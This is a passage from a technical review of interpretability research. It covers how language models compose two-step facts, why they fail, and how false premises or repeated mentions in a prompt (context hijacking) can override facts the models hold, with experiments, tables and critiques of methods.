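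In symbols, with the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix V and the activation as h, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of the two concepts in h, and σ exchanges those amounts. Plain inner products would misstate the amounts. If both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" has inner products of 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, whereas the pseudoinverse gives 5 and 1.

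The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely answer. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A related experiment gives one reason why swaps fail. The researchers exchanged concepts such as "France" and "China" in 16 different prompts, including "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of", so the same exchange had to change the capital in one prompt and the continent in another. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Most failures occurred where the J-lens direction of the original concept was only weakly present. Countries were most strongly present and swapped most reliably,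 while number words were most weakly present. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens misses. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the intermediate.

### Whether the spider direction already contains "8"

The swap would prove much less if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8". Exchanging "spider" for "ant" might then change the answer directly, by removing some of the "8" direction and adding some of the "6" direction, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

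To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers themselves, "8" for "6", at different depths. If swapping the intermediates worked only through a hidden answer component, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the swap of intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model looks up the answer from the intermediate. Changing "spider" early redirects the lookup, whereas changing "8" early has little effect because the model hasn't yet computed it.

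The timing also counts against a looser version of the objection, in which the model never forms an intermediate and instead adds up general associations, such as "French" and "capital city" for Paris. If so, "France" and "Paris" would share the association "French", and swapping either pair should work at about the same depth. But the 17% is a median, so the model may still answer some questions this way.

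Another test used 90 two-step questions to examine which part of the model's representation has this effect. The researchers built a direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Because the questions differed, no single answer such as "8" should be prominent in the direction. They then split each direction into a weighted sum of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The weighted sum typically accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance.

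| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the new intermediate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part clamped | 6% |

In clamping, the researchers held the activation's components along the intermediate's J-lens directions at their values from the undisturbed run. The fall from 28% to 6% indicates that the remainder acts mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-lens directions. But clamping also keeps the original concept at full strength, and it can then compete with the replacement, so the 6% may overstate this dependence somewhat. For diagnosis, the result means that the small part of the activation that the J-lens can read carries most of an intermediate's influence on the answer.

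Removing that part broadly impairs two-step recall. The researchers ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was already likely to output. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Performance on open-ended trivia also fell, so the line between one-step and two-step recall is not sharp.

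### Types of wrong answer

After the swap, the model gives an answer that is correct for a sibling of the true intermediate. Errors that occur without a swap take this form and several others. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of chains of facts, for which LLaMA-2-7B could answer each step separately but failed to combine them. The table regroups the error types they found among 200 two-step examples.

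| Type of wrong answer | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intermediate itself | Head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship | Emmanuel Macron | France | 36% |
| A sibling of the answer | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles, New York | 14% |
| The result of a shortcut | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | England | Italy | 12% |
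| The answer for a different intermediate, or for none | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United States | United Kingdom, Italy | 15% |

The other 23% fit none of these types. Some rows list two wrong answers because the researchers asked each question in up to three wordings.

"Los Angeles" is the same kind of error as "Sydney". The model identified the United States but named a famous city instead of the capital. "Italy" in the third row is the home country of the footballer Chinaglia, and the model appears to have linked it to his name without the intermediate step of football.

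The last row is harder to interpret. Li, Jiang and colleagues call this type distortion and attribute it to the loss of the intermediate, the singer Donna Summer. But the song's producers were Giorgio Moroder, an Italian, and Pete Bellotte, an Englishman, so a model that reached the producers instead of the singer could also have given either wrong answer. This would be similar to the case of the ant in place of the spider. One could test this by looking for the producers' names in the middle layers and replacing them with Summer's.

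The researchers used the logit lens at the last token to examine one example of each type. "France" appeared in the middle layers, but more weakly than when they asked directly for the head of state of France. "United States" appeared only at the last layer, too late for the model to use it to find the capital. "Football" appeared much more weakly than in the direct question about the sport, while the curve for "Italy" closely followed its curve for the question "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia". "Donna Summer" never showed a peak. The same kind of output can have other causes, and four examples cannot establish how often each pattern accompanies each type of error.

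The researchers also tested whether the intermediate affects the final answer. They altered the activation at the last token so that the logit lens gave the intermediate the lowest score of any token, while changing the other scores as little as possible. This lowered the probability of the final answer. They then traced the use of the intermediate to attention around layers 18 and 19 and edited the weights there so that a two-step question would produce the same attention output as the direct question about its second step. The edit also corrected rewordings and other questions with the same first step. Like the repair for single facts, it requires knowing the correct intermediate in advance.

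### Intermediates that arrive too late

A model passes each token through its layers once, so both lookups have to fit into the same layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens when the first lookup uses too many of them. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", in which John Lennon is the intermediate and Yoko Ono is the answer. For each of six open models, they compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

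Patchscopes, the method used to read the activations, makes the model describe its own activation in words. The researcher writes a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's activation with the one being studied. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever that activation contains. This can reveal a full name, such as "John Lennon", at layers where the logit lens shows nothing useful.

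In the correct cases, the intermediate typically became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers. Information about it moved to the last token through the middle layers, and the answer became readable there in later layers. Because of this order, a model that knows both facts can still fail. If Lennon becomes available only after the layers that could look up his wife, the remaining layers may not be able to complete the second step.

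Back-patching tests this explanation by giving the second step more layers. The researchers recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. The patch adds no information from outside the model. If a representation of Lennon became available at layer 20, for example, the patch could insert it at layer 8, and all the layers from there on could work on the second step.

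| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate first readable, correct answers | Intermediate first readable, wrong answers | Errors repaired at the end of the first step | Errors repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
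| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The second and third columns give the average layer at which the intermediate became readable. In four of the six models, this happened later when the final answer was wrong, though the difference is tiny for LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it happened slightly earlier. Pythia 6.9B also has the highest repair rate in the table, so a successful back-patch does not prove that the intermediate was late.

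LLaMA 3 8B fits the explanation best. When it answered correctly, the intermediate became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the first sign of information moving to the last token came at about layer 10. When it answered wrongly, the order was reversed: movement began at about layer 7, and the intermediate became readable only at layer 11.9. The model seems to have passed on information from the first position before it had found the intermediate. The comparison is loose because one of the tests for movement counted any change in a wrong answer, but counted a change in a correct answer only if the correct answer was lost.

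The repair rates also need careful interpretation, because Biran and colleagues counted an error as repaired if any pair of layers produced the correct answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and with so many tries, some patches may succeed because they disturb the wrong answer. Choosing the successful pair in practice would require already knowing the answer. The researchers do not offer back-patching as a practical method, and they expect that letting the model write out its steps would work far better.

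The later layers may be unable to perform the second step because of how the second fact appeared in training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which let them control exactly what the models had seen. All the facts appeared in training as single questions, but only some also appeared in two-step questions. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact was one they had practised in two-step form. If it had appeared only as a single question, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted.

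The difficulty lay in the upper layers, not in the intermediate. The intermediate formed by layer 5 of the model's eight layers, and on two-step questions from the training set, the researchers could replace it with the same entity's representation from another question and still get the correct answer. On one-step questions, the lower layers complete the lookup, and the upper layers only convert the answer into the output format. Zhang and colleagues found that an almost perfectly linear map could reproduce that conversion. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up those facts from an intermediate.

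Two changes to training fixed the fault. In one, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as internal activations instead of words. In the other, they gave the upper and lower halves of the model the same weights and sent the activations through twice. The second pass could then use the same lookup as the first, much as back-patching allows, and the model succeeded on every type of two-step question. An eight-layer model trained on artificial facts is very different from a commercial system, but the experiment shows that a model can store both facts, form the correct intermediate and still be unable to use it.

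### The intermediate as the rival

The most common error in the table of types is to give the intermediate as the answer, and it has a more specific explanation. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied 568 questions about family relations in Llama 2 7B, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold. Two possible wrong answers are the intermediate, Mozart's mother Maria, and his wife Constanze, whom the model would reach by skipping "mother". The model preferred the correct person in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate in 42.4% and the person reached by skipping a step in 5.3%.

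Word order contributes to the problem. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activation at "mother" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the first case, the word after "is" should be "Maria", so the upper layers at "mother" prepare that name for output. When attention at the last token draws on those layers, it copies the intermediate "Maria" already in the form of an answer.

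When the model answered "Maria", the position of "mother" influenced the output more than in the correct cases. That position holds the intermediate the model needs, but the last token draws on it only at around layer 28, and the last layer is 31. The few remaining layers can raise Leopold's score a little, while the copied information raises Maria's score directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy adds 3 to Maria's logit and the remaining layers add 1 to Leopold's. The logit difference then moves by 2 towards Maria, even though the model has used its stored information about Maria's husband.

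This finding modifies the account by Biran and colleagues. The late layers still contain some of the knowledge for the second step, but it contributes too little to overtake the intermediate. To fix this, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou added a component that lets lower layers read the higher-layer activations of other positions. It improved accuracy in four language models on five reasoning datasets. On an arithmetic test, a one-layer transformer with this component matched an ordinary two-layer one.

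### Shortcuts past the intermediate

A model can also answer a two-step question without forming the intermediate, if words in the question are directly associated with an answer. The result is often correct. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "United States" from her nationality, without finding the year 1984. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer when a model is asked for the nationality of C. Auguste Dupin's creator. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. Li, Jiang and colleagues give "France" as a typical shortcut error on this question.

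*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of shortcuts. The subject may often appear near the answer in training text, as with Johansson and the United States, or the wording of the relation may favour a common answer whatever the subject, as "the country of" does. Deleting part of the question can test for both. Biran and colleagues, for example, excluded a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

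Shortcuts can make models look much better at two-step recall than they are. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in a large public collection of training text. They built a replacement dataset of 7,232 questions, each with a subject and answer that never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents, and also removed questions a model could guess. They scored each model on questions where it knew both facts. Without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

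The accuracy of the best models of 2024 depended heavily on the type of intermediate. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6% when the intermediate was a country, but only 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. Their overall scores of 7.6% and 8.4% mostly reflect the questions with a year as the intermediate, which make up 96% of the dataset. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its steps. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes found the intermediate more often when it was a country than when it was a year, consistent with the difference in accuracy. Yang and colleagues suspect that training data contains more facts about countries, alone and in combination.

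*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested performed close to random guessing on two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to show the ability, and even they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts. The Claude models in the swap experiments are much stronger, and a successful swap is evidence against a shortcut. If the model had gone straight from "webs" to "8", replacing "spider" with "ant" should not have produced "6".

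In questions with more than two steps, direct associations can become readable before the intermediates do. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, they found the expected order, with the intermediate readable before the answer. But on four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token, while the first intermediate became readable only at layer 5.6, at the subject. A strict chain in which each step waits for the previous one cannot produce this order. The researchers propose that the words at the end of the question activate likely answers early, and that this acts as a kind of intuition when the model selects its answer.

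They tested the effect by replacing single activations with versions from a run in which noise had obscured the subject. In the older and weaker GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disturbing the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. GPT-J apparently relied more on direct association, even when its answers were correct.

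The table includes only questions for which the model answered each individual step correctly, so it also shows how often the model knows every fact but still gets the full question wrong.

| Model | Wrong on two steps | Wrong on three steps | Wrong on four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues found that in these failures, facts from later steps were less readable in the early layers than in successful cases. Even near the output, the correct answer often did not stand out from the intermediates. Both problems resemble the failures of enrichment and extraction in single facts, except that here the model can retrieve each fact when asked for it alone.

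### Longer chains and the heads that tip the balance

Writing out the steps removes much of the difficulty, because the model can read each intermediate from the text when it works on later steps. But a wrong intermediate, once written, can make everything after it wrong. The probability of a flawless chain is the product of the probabilities that each step is right, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

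*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong inside models as such chains grow. It tests four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on seven tasks whose length can vary without changing how they are solved. Two tasks are symbolic (tracking a yes-or-no state through a series of actions, and joining the last letters of words), two are arithmetic (multiplying long numbers, and adding and subtracting several numbers), two are programming puzzles, and one is counting objects.

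In each task, most failures came from one or two types of mistake, which became more common as the chains grew longer, while the rest changed little. When Qwen2.5-7B had to track a state through 50 actions, 78.6% of its errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers could therefore focus on the token where the model chose the wrong name and compare it with similar points where it chose the right one.

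Certain attention heads in the later layers write the answer into the residual stream, and six of the ten most important heads were the same for correct and wrong predictions. In two of these heads, the wrong token had an average logit-lens rank of 2.5 and the correct token 4.3. Both tokens entered the model's top ten between about layers 20 and 26. The correct computation was still present, but the wrong one narrowly outweighed it.

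To find which heads in the early and middle layers contributed to the model's original choice, the researchers switched off one head at a time, setting its output to zero, and checked whether the probability of that choice fell. Apart from a few basic heads that every prediction needed, the heads that contributed to correct choices hardly overlapped with those that contributed to wrong ones, which the researchers call erroneous processing heads. Switching off any one of four erroneous processing heads in Qwen2.5-7B raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6. Three of the four are in the model's first layer, far from the layers that produce the answer.

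After the repair, 14 of the 15 most important heads were the same as in predictions that had been correct from the start. The model therefore seems to have returned to its normal method once the interference stopped. On new examples from two tasks, switching off an interfering head corrected many errors and left most correct predictions unchanged.

To use this while a model is writing, a program has to determine when to intervene and which head to switch off. The same heads were often behind errors across tasks, so the researchers listed 8 to 10 candidates for each model. They trained a second, much smaller model to choose from the list based on the text so far. Whenever the main model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold, the method, which they call test-time correction, switches off each of the three most promising heads in a separate run and decides by a vote over the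 three results. The researchers also tried an ideal version in which the program is given the exact locations of the errors.

Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent for the original model, then with test-time correction, then with the ideal version.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3 | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a state | 48.3 / 60.4 / 81.2 | 51.2 / 55.8 / 65.2 | 70.0 / 82.0 / 88.0 | 98.7 / 100 / 100 |
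| Multiplication | 43.0 / 48.2 / 58.3 | 8.1 / 11.5 / 15.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 24.7 / 29.3 / 47.1 |
| Joining last letters | 11.7 / 16.2 / 23.0 | 53.1 / 56.1 / 59.6 | 81.0 / 82.3 / 90.7 | 67.5 / 68.0 / 71.0 |
| Puzzle 1 (LeetCode 1598) | 56.8 / 66.6 / 71.3 | 9.2 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 15.2 / 28.2 / 32.7 | 96.9 / 97.0 / 99.0 |
| Addition and subtraction | 39.2 / 46.0 / 62.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 / 4.0 | 22.9 / 39.4 / 47.0 | 92.7 / 93.6 / 95.8 |
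| Counting objects | 52.0 / 56.0 / 76.0 | 30.9 / 45.0 / 45.0 | 68.8 / 67.8 / 76.4 | 85.0 / 88.1 / 90.0 |
| Puzzle 2 (LeetCode 1450) | 41.1 / 46.0 / 54.5 | 72.0 / 76.0 / 82.0 | 4.5 / 7.8 / 10.1 | 98.0 / 99.0 / 100 |
| **Average, as reported** | **41.7 / 48.5 / 61.3** | **32.2 / 37.1 / 41.7** | **37.5 / 43.9 / 49.3** | **80.5 / 82.1 / 86.1** |

The average gain was 5 to 7 percentage points for the three weaker models and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, which had less room to improve. Each task had only 100 test questions, so a gain of a few points on one task could be due to chance. But accuracy fell in only one of the 28 combinations of model and task. DoLa, an existing method that reduces false statements by comparing the predictions of different layers, raised average accuracy slightly for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it for the other three models.

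For Qwen2.5-7B, the practical method gained 6.8 points, about a third of the ideal method's 19.6. Much of the difficulty is evidently in detecting errors as they happen, since uncertainty is an imperfect sign of them. The method can also fail by choosing the wrong head. The small model's first choice for Qwen2.5-7B was a helpful head in 79.6% of cases on the tasks it had trained on, but in only 53.4% on the two tasks it had not seen.

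Knowing exactly where the errors occur did not raise LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on multiplication above zero. Switching off a head can help when a wrong candidate outweighs the correct one, but on these problems the model may have had no correct candidate.

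## Falsehoods in the prompt that override a fact the model holds

In the errors described so far, the competing candidate came from the model's own associations, but it can also come from the prompt. The question "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" calls London the capital of France, and a model that can name the real capital may still answer with the population of London. A model is often right to follow the prompt over its memory, because facts change and users have information that it lacks. Answering with London's population is an associative error only if the correct candidate was available and the one from the prompt overrode it.

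### One falsehood in five framings

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied such errors in Minerva-7B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They paired each of 25 facts with a false name, such as Caravaggio instead of Leonardo as the painter of the Mona Lisa. They presented each falsehood to the model in Italian, using five framings. One presupposes the falsehood, as in the question about London. The other four put it forward openly and then ask for the truth.

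| Framing of the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 | Wrong answers with the correct name readable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed | 18 | 18 |
| Appeal to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| Invented source | 3 | 1 |
| False premise | 3 | 3 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 |

The model also correctly answered all 20 control prompts with true premises. So it usually rejected a falsehood when the prompt asked about it, but usually didn't challenge one that the prompt assumed.

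The paper attributes the gap to the framing alone and says the question is the same in each framing, but its list of prompts contradicts this. Only six of the 25 presupposed prompts ask for the disputed name, as in "Who painted Caravaggio's Mona Lisa?" The other 19 ask for something else, such as a date, a length or a population. To get these right, the model has to correct the false premise without being asked to. If it is asked how many litres of blood the liver filters each day, for example, it has to mention the kidneys. The gap therefore mixes the effect of presupposing a falsehood with the effect of asking a different question.

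Other studies find that framing has a large effect. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) graded prompts by how strongly they presupposed a claim. Without reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B was right about 72.7% of false claims at the weakest level and 15.5% at the strongest. With medium reasoning, the figures were 78.8% and 29.6%.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false premises, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they appeared alone but only 10.0% inside a request, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of this drop reflects following that instruction rather than association.

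Small changes in wording can reverse the outcome. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the true capital in 95.0%. A count from one set of prompts, like the 18 out of 25 for Minerva, is therefore weak evidence of how easily falsehoods in a prompt override the facts a model holds in general.

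### Said, suppressed and not represented

Davide and Collovà classify the correct answer as said, suppressed or not represented. It is said if it appears in the model's text. It is suppressed if the model gives a wrong answer but the J-lens ranks the correct name among its top ten tokens in at least one layer from 19 to 29. It is not represented if the model gives a wrong answer and the correct name never reaches the top ten in those layers. The researchers estimated that concepts the model can put into words are readable in this band, which spans 61–94% of the model's depth.

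Of the 29 wrong answers, 25 were classed as suppressed because the correct name ranked in the top ten in the J-lens, and the other four were classed as not represented. The suppressed count would fall to 20 if the correct name had to reach the top five, and to five if it had to rank first. With the same cutoff of ten, the logit lens found 21 suppressed cases, because four names that ranked eighth or ninth in the J-lens ranked between 17th and 21st in the logit lens. The researchers had to leave out names that take several tokens, which biases the test towards famous people and places.

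On a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens listed rival painters at 16% of depth, around the fifth layer, where the logit lens showed nothing related. This suggests that the competition starts long before the answer. But a single early reading is weak evidence, because the J-lens is noisy in the first third of the model. There, it found six correct names that the logit lens missed, and missed four that the logit lens found.

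The presence of several painters is a further problem, because Leonardo can reach the top ten if the model activates painters in general, even if it has not retrieved who painted the Mona Lisa. Comparing his rank with that of Raphael, who is neither the true painter nor the one named in the prompt, would help check this, but the study reports no such baseline for the lens. Minerva did name Leonardo under two of the five framings, so it stores the fact, but this doesn't show that it retrieved the fact when it answered wrongly.

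The J-lens can also be used to look for signs that a model registers a claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B while it processed answers that treated a false fact as true. A fine-tuned version of the model had written these answers. The words surfaced much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. Such a signal would strengthen a diagnosis of suppression, because a list of related names would not produce it.

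### Removing the false name

To test whether the false name caused the errors, Davide and Collovà removed its J-lens direction from the residual stream at every token position in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. Two people judged the new answers without knowing which direction had been removed.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|
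| The false name | 11 | 22 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| The correct name | 0 | 12 |

The judges assessed only the first two rows. An automatic search for the correct name found no corrections in the other two. Of the 14 answers that removing the false name failed to correct, five improved partly, six didn't change and three got worse. The six unchanged answers included the two suppressed cases about the Mona Lisa.

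The 25 cases are not independent, because they cover only 20 facts. Four of the 11 corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys, not the liver, filter the blood. If each fact is counted once, the intervention corrected eight facts and the random direction corrected none. The paper's exact test then gives a p-value of about 0.008 instead of 0.001, so chance remains an unlikely explanation. The success rate is much less certain. The paper's 95% interval runs from 27% to 63%, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the cases as independent.

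In 18 of the 25 cases, the prompt presupposes the falsehood, so the experiment also provides little evidence about falsehoods that a prompt asserts openly. The researchers suspect that the model's training rewarded agreeable answers, mostly in English. They propose testing the model before its instruction training and translating the prompts into English, but did neither.

### Whether the removal only forbids the word

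A simpler explanation of the corrections is that the intervention stops the model from writing the false name, so the next candidate takes its place. Suppose London has a logit of 5, Paris 4 and Rome 2. Barring London from the output would make the model answer "Paris" without changing anything else in the model. That would show that Paris was the runner-up, which is useful for a diagnosis, but not that "London" had been holding "Paris" back in earlier layers, as the word "suppressed" implies.

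Two of the study's results fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the direction of the correct name on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers. One answer said that the Mona Lisa was painted by "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The sentence kept its form and lost only the name, as one would expect from a ban on the word. The intervention also worked about equally well when the direction was the word's row of the unembedding matrix, which directly sets the word's logit. An automatic check found the correct name in 12 answers with this direction and in 13 with the J-lens direction.

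There are also reasons to think that the removal does more than ban the name. It affects every position, including the one where the prompt says "London", so attention heads in later layers have less of the name to copy. And five of the eight corrected prompts that presupposed a falsehood asked for something other than the name, such as the year Newton published his theory of relativity. A ban on "Newton" would not force the model to mention Einstein. Still, answers to such questions often repeat the name from the question, and a ban at that point could lead the model to write "Einstein" instead.

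The study lacks a control that lowers the false word's final score until the model cannot choose it, without changing the activations. If this control also corrected 11 answers, the internal removal would add nothing beyond blocking the word, but if it corrected fewer, the difference would measure the effect inside the model.

The existing controls are weaker than they look. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions carries, on average, only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes the vector very little. Removing the correct name is also a weak control, because it is very unlikely to make the model produce that name. A better control would remove another name of the same kind, such as Madrid in the question about London and Paris.

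### The probe that restored nothing

Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to distinguish true from false premises, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts. It was most accurate at layer 10, where it classified 77% of held-out cases correctly. Removing the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29 corrected none of the 25 answers and changed the text of only three. They conclude that a model can carry information about truth that a probe can read but that does not control the model's output.

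The experiment doesn't establish this. In the layers where the researchers removed the direction, the probe's accuracy was only about 61%. More importantly, if the direction does signal that a premise is false, there is no reason to expect that removing it would produce a correction. Strengthening the signal would be a fairer test.

Experiments of this type have had more success. Chen and colleagues took pairs of prompts in which Qwen3.5-9B corrected a premise in one and went along with it in the other. They averaged the difference between the two activations and added the resulting direction to a middle layer as the model wrote. The model then corrected the premise in 58.2% of the prompts where it previously had not. This direction represents the behaviour of correcting rather than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the Minerva test. It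 intervened on the directions that separate true from false statements in Llama-3-8B, and the probability of the correct answer tended to rise even after several false sentences. The null result in Minerva is therefore limited to one probe and one way of using it.

### Context hijacking

A prompt can introduce a competing answer without stating anything false. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2B both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that both models answered "Chicago" if the prompt first said that the tower is not in Chicago. LLaMA-7B did so after eight copies of the denial, and a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions did so when the prompt also included a sentence about the Chicago River. The researchers call this effect context hijacking.

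CounterFact is a dataset of 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer. Putting "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt made models prefer the false answer "Guam" more often, and repeating the sentence up to five times strengthened the effect. True denials, such as a statement that a place is not in Guam, had the same effect. When the sentence named the correct answer instead ("Do not think of Paris"), the models became more accurate, so the mention of a word affected these models more than the meaning of the sentence did.

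On questions about the languages people speak, mentioning the related word "France" was enough to make the wrong answer "French" more likely. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The prompt also acts through associations, much as the name "Australia" makes "Sydney" more likely.

### The associative-memory model

To explain hijacking, Jiang and colleagues treat recall as associative memory, in which partial clues bring back a stored item. As in the additive account, "Paris" completes "The capital of France is" because it fits both "capital" and "France".

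In their mathematical version, m yes-or-no features describe each word, so there are 2^m words. The distance D between two words is the number of features on which they differ. The task starts from a hidden target word, which never appears in the context. In the version without noise, the probability that another word appears there falls with its distance from the target:

p(word | target) ∝ exp(−D/β)

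The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls. The model sees a context of L such words and has to name the target.

Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single attention layer can do this. Its attention weighs all context words equally, so it simply measures how often each one occurs. A matrix then gives every possible answer y a score:

score(y) = share of context words that differ from y in exactly one feature

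With at least three features and no noise, a long enough context makes the error rate arbitrarily small. The researchers also trained such transformers on a noisier version of the task, without setting the matrix in advance. Replacing the trained matrix with the one from the proof did not significantly lower accuracy, which suggests that training found a similar solution.

Hijacking happens because the model scores each answer by the share of context words that are one feature away from it. Suppose that six of ten context words are one feature away from "Paris" and the other four are one feature away from "Chicago". Paris scores 0.6 and Chicago 0.4. If someone adds five more words that are one feature away from Chicago, Paris falls to 6/15 = 0.4 and Chicago rises to 9/15 = 0.6. The model then answers "Chicago", although all the original clues are still there. In a simulation that mixed the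 contexts of two targets, the trained transformer moved towards the false target as that target's share of the context grew.

The model leaves out much of what needs explaining. It ignores word order, so "not" cannot reverse a sentence's meaning. Hijacking by denial follows from that assumption. The score in the proof also counts only words one feature away from an answer and excludes the answer itself, so a mention of "Chicago" adds nothing to Chicago's own score. The construction therefore explains the Eiffel Tower example, which probably also involves copying, less well than it explains how "France" can lead to "French".

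### Later tests of hijacking

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, reproduced the effect in three sizes of GPT-2. They repeated the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" until the model named basketball as his best sport. This took two copies of the sentence for the 12-layer model, eight for the 24-layer model and 11 for the 36-layer model. In their theory, each layer performs one step of learning from the examples in the prompt, and deeper models take finer steps, so misleading examples affect them less. But the deeper versions of GPT-2 also have more parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

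Fouilhé and colleagues compared how a false statement and its denial affect the Pythia models. The table gives the share of 2,000 prompts on which each model preferred the wrong capital after a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" or a denial such as "The capital of Poland is not London".

| Pythia model | After the false statement | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% |
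| 410M | 89% | 81% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% |

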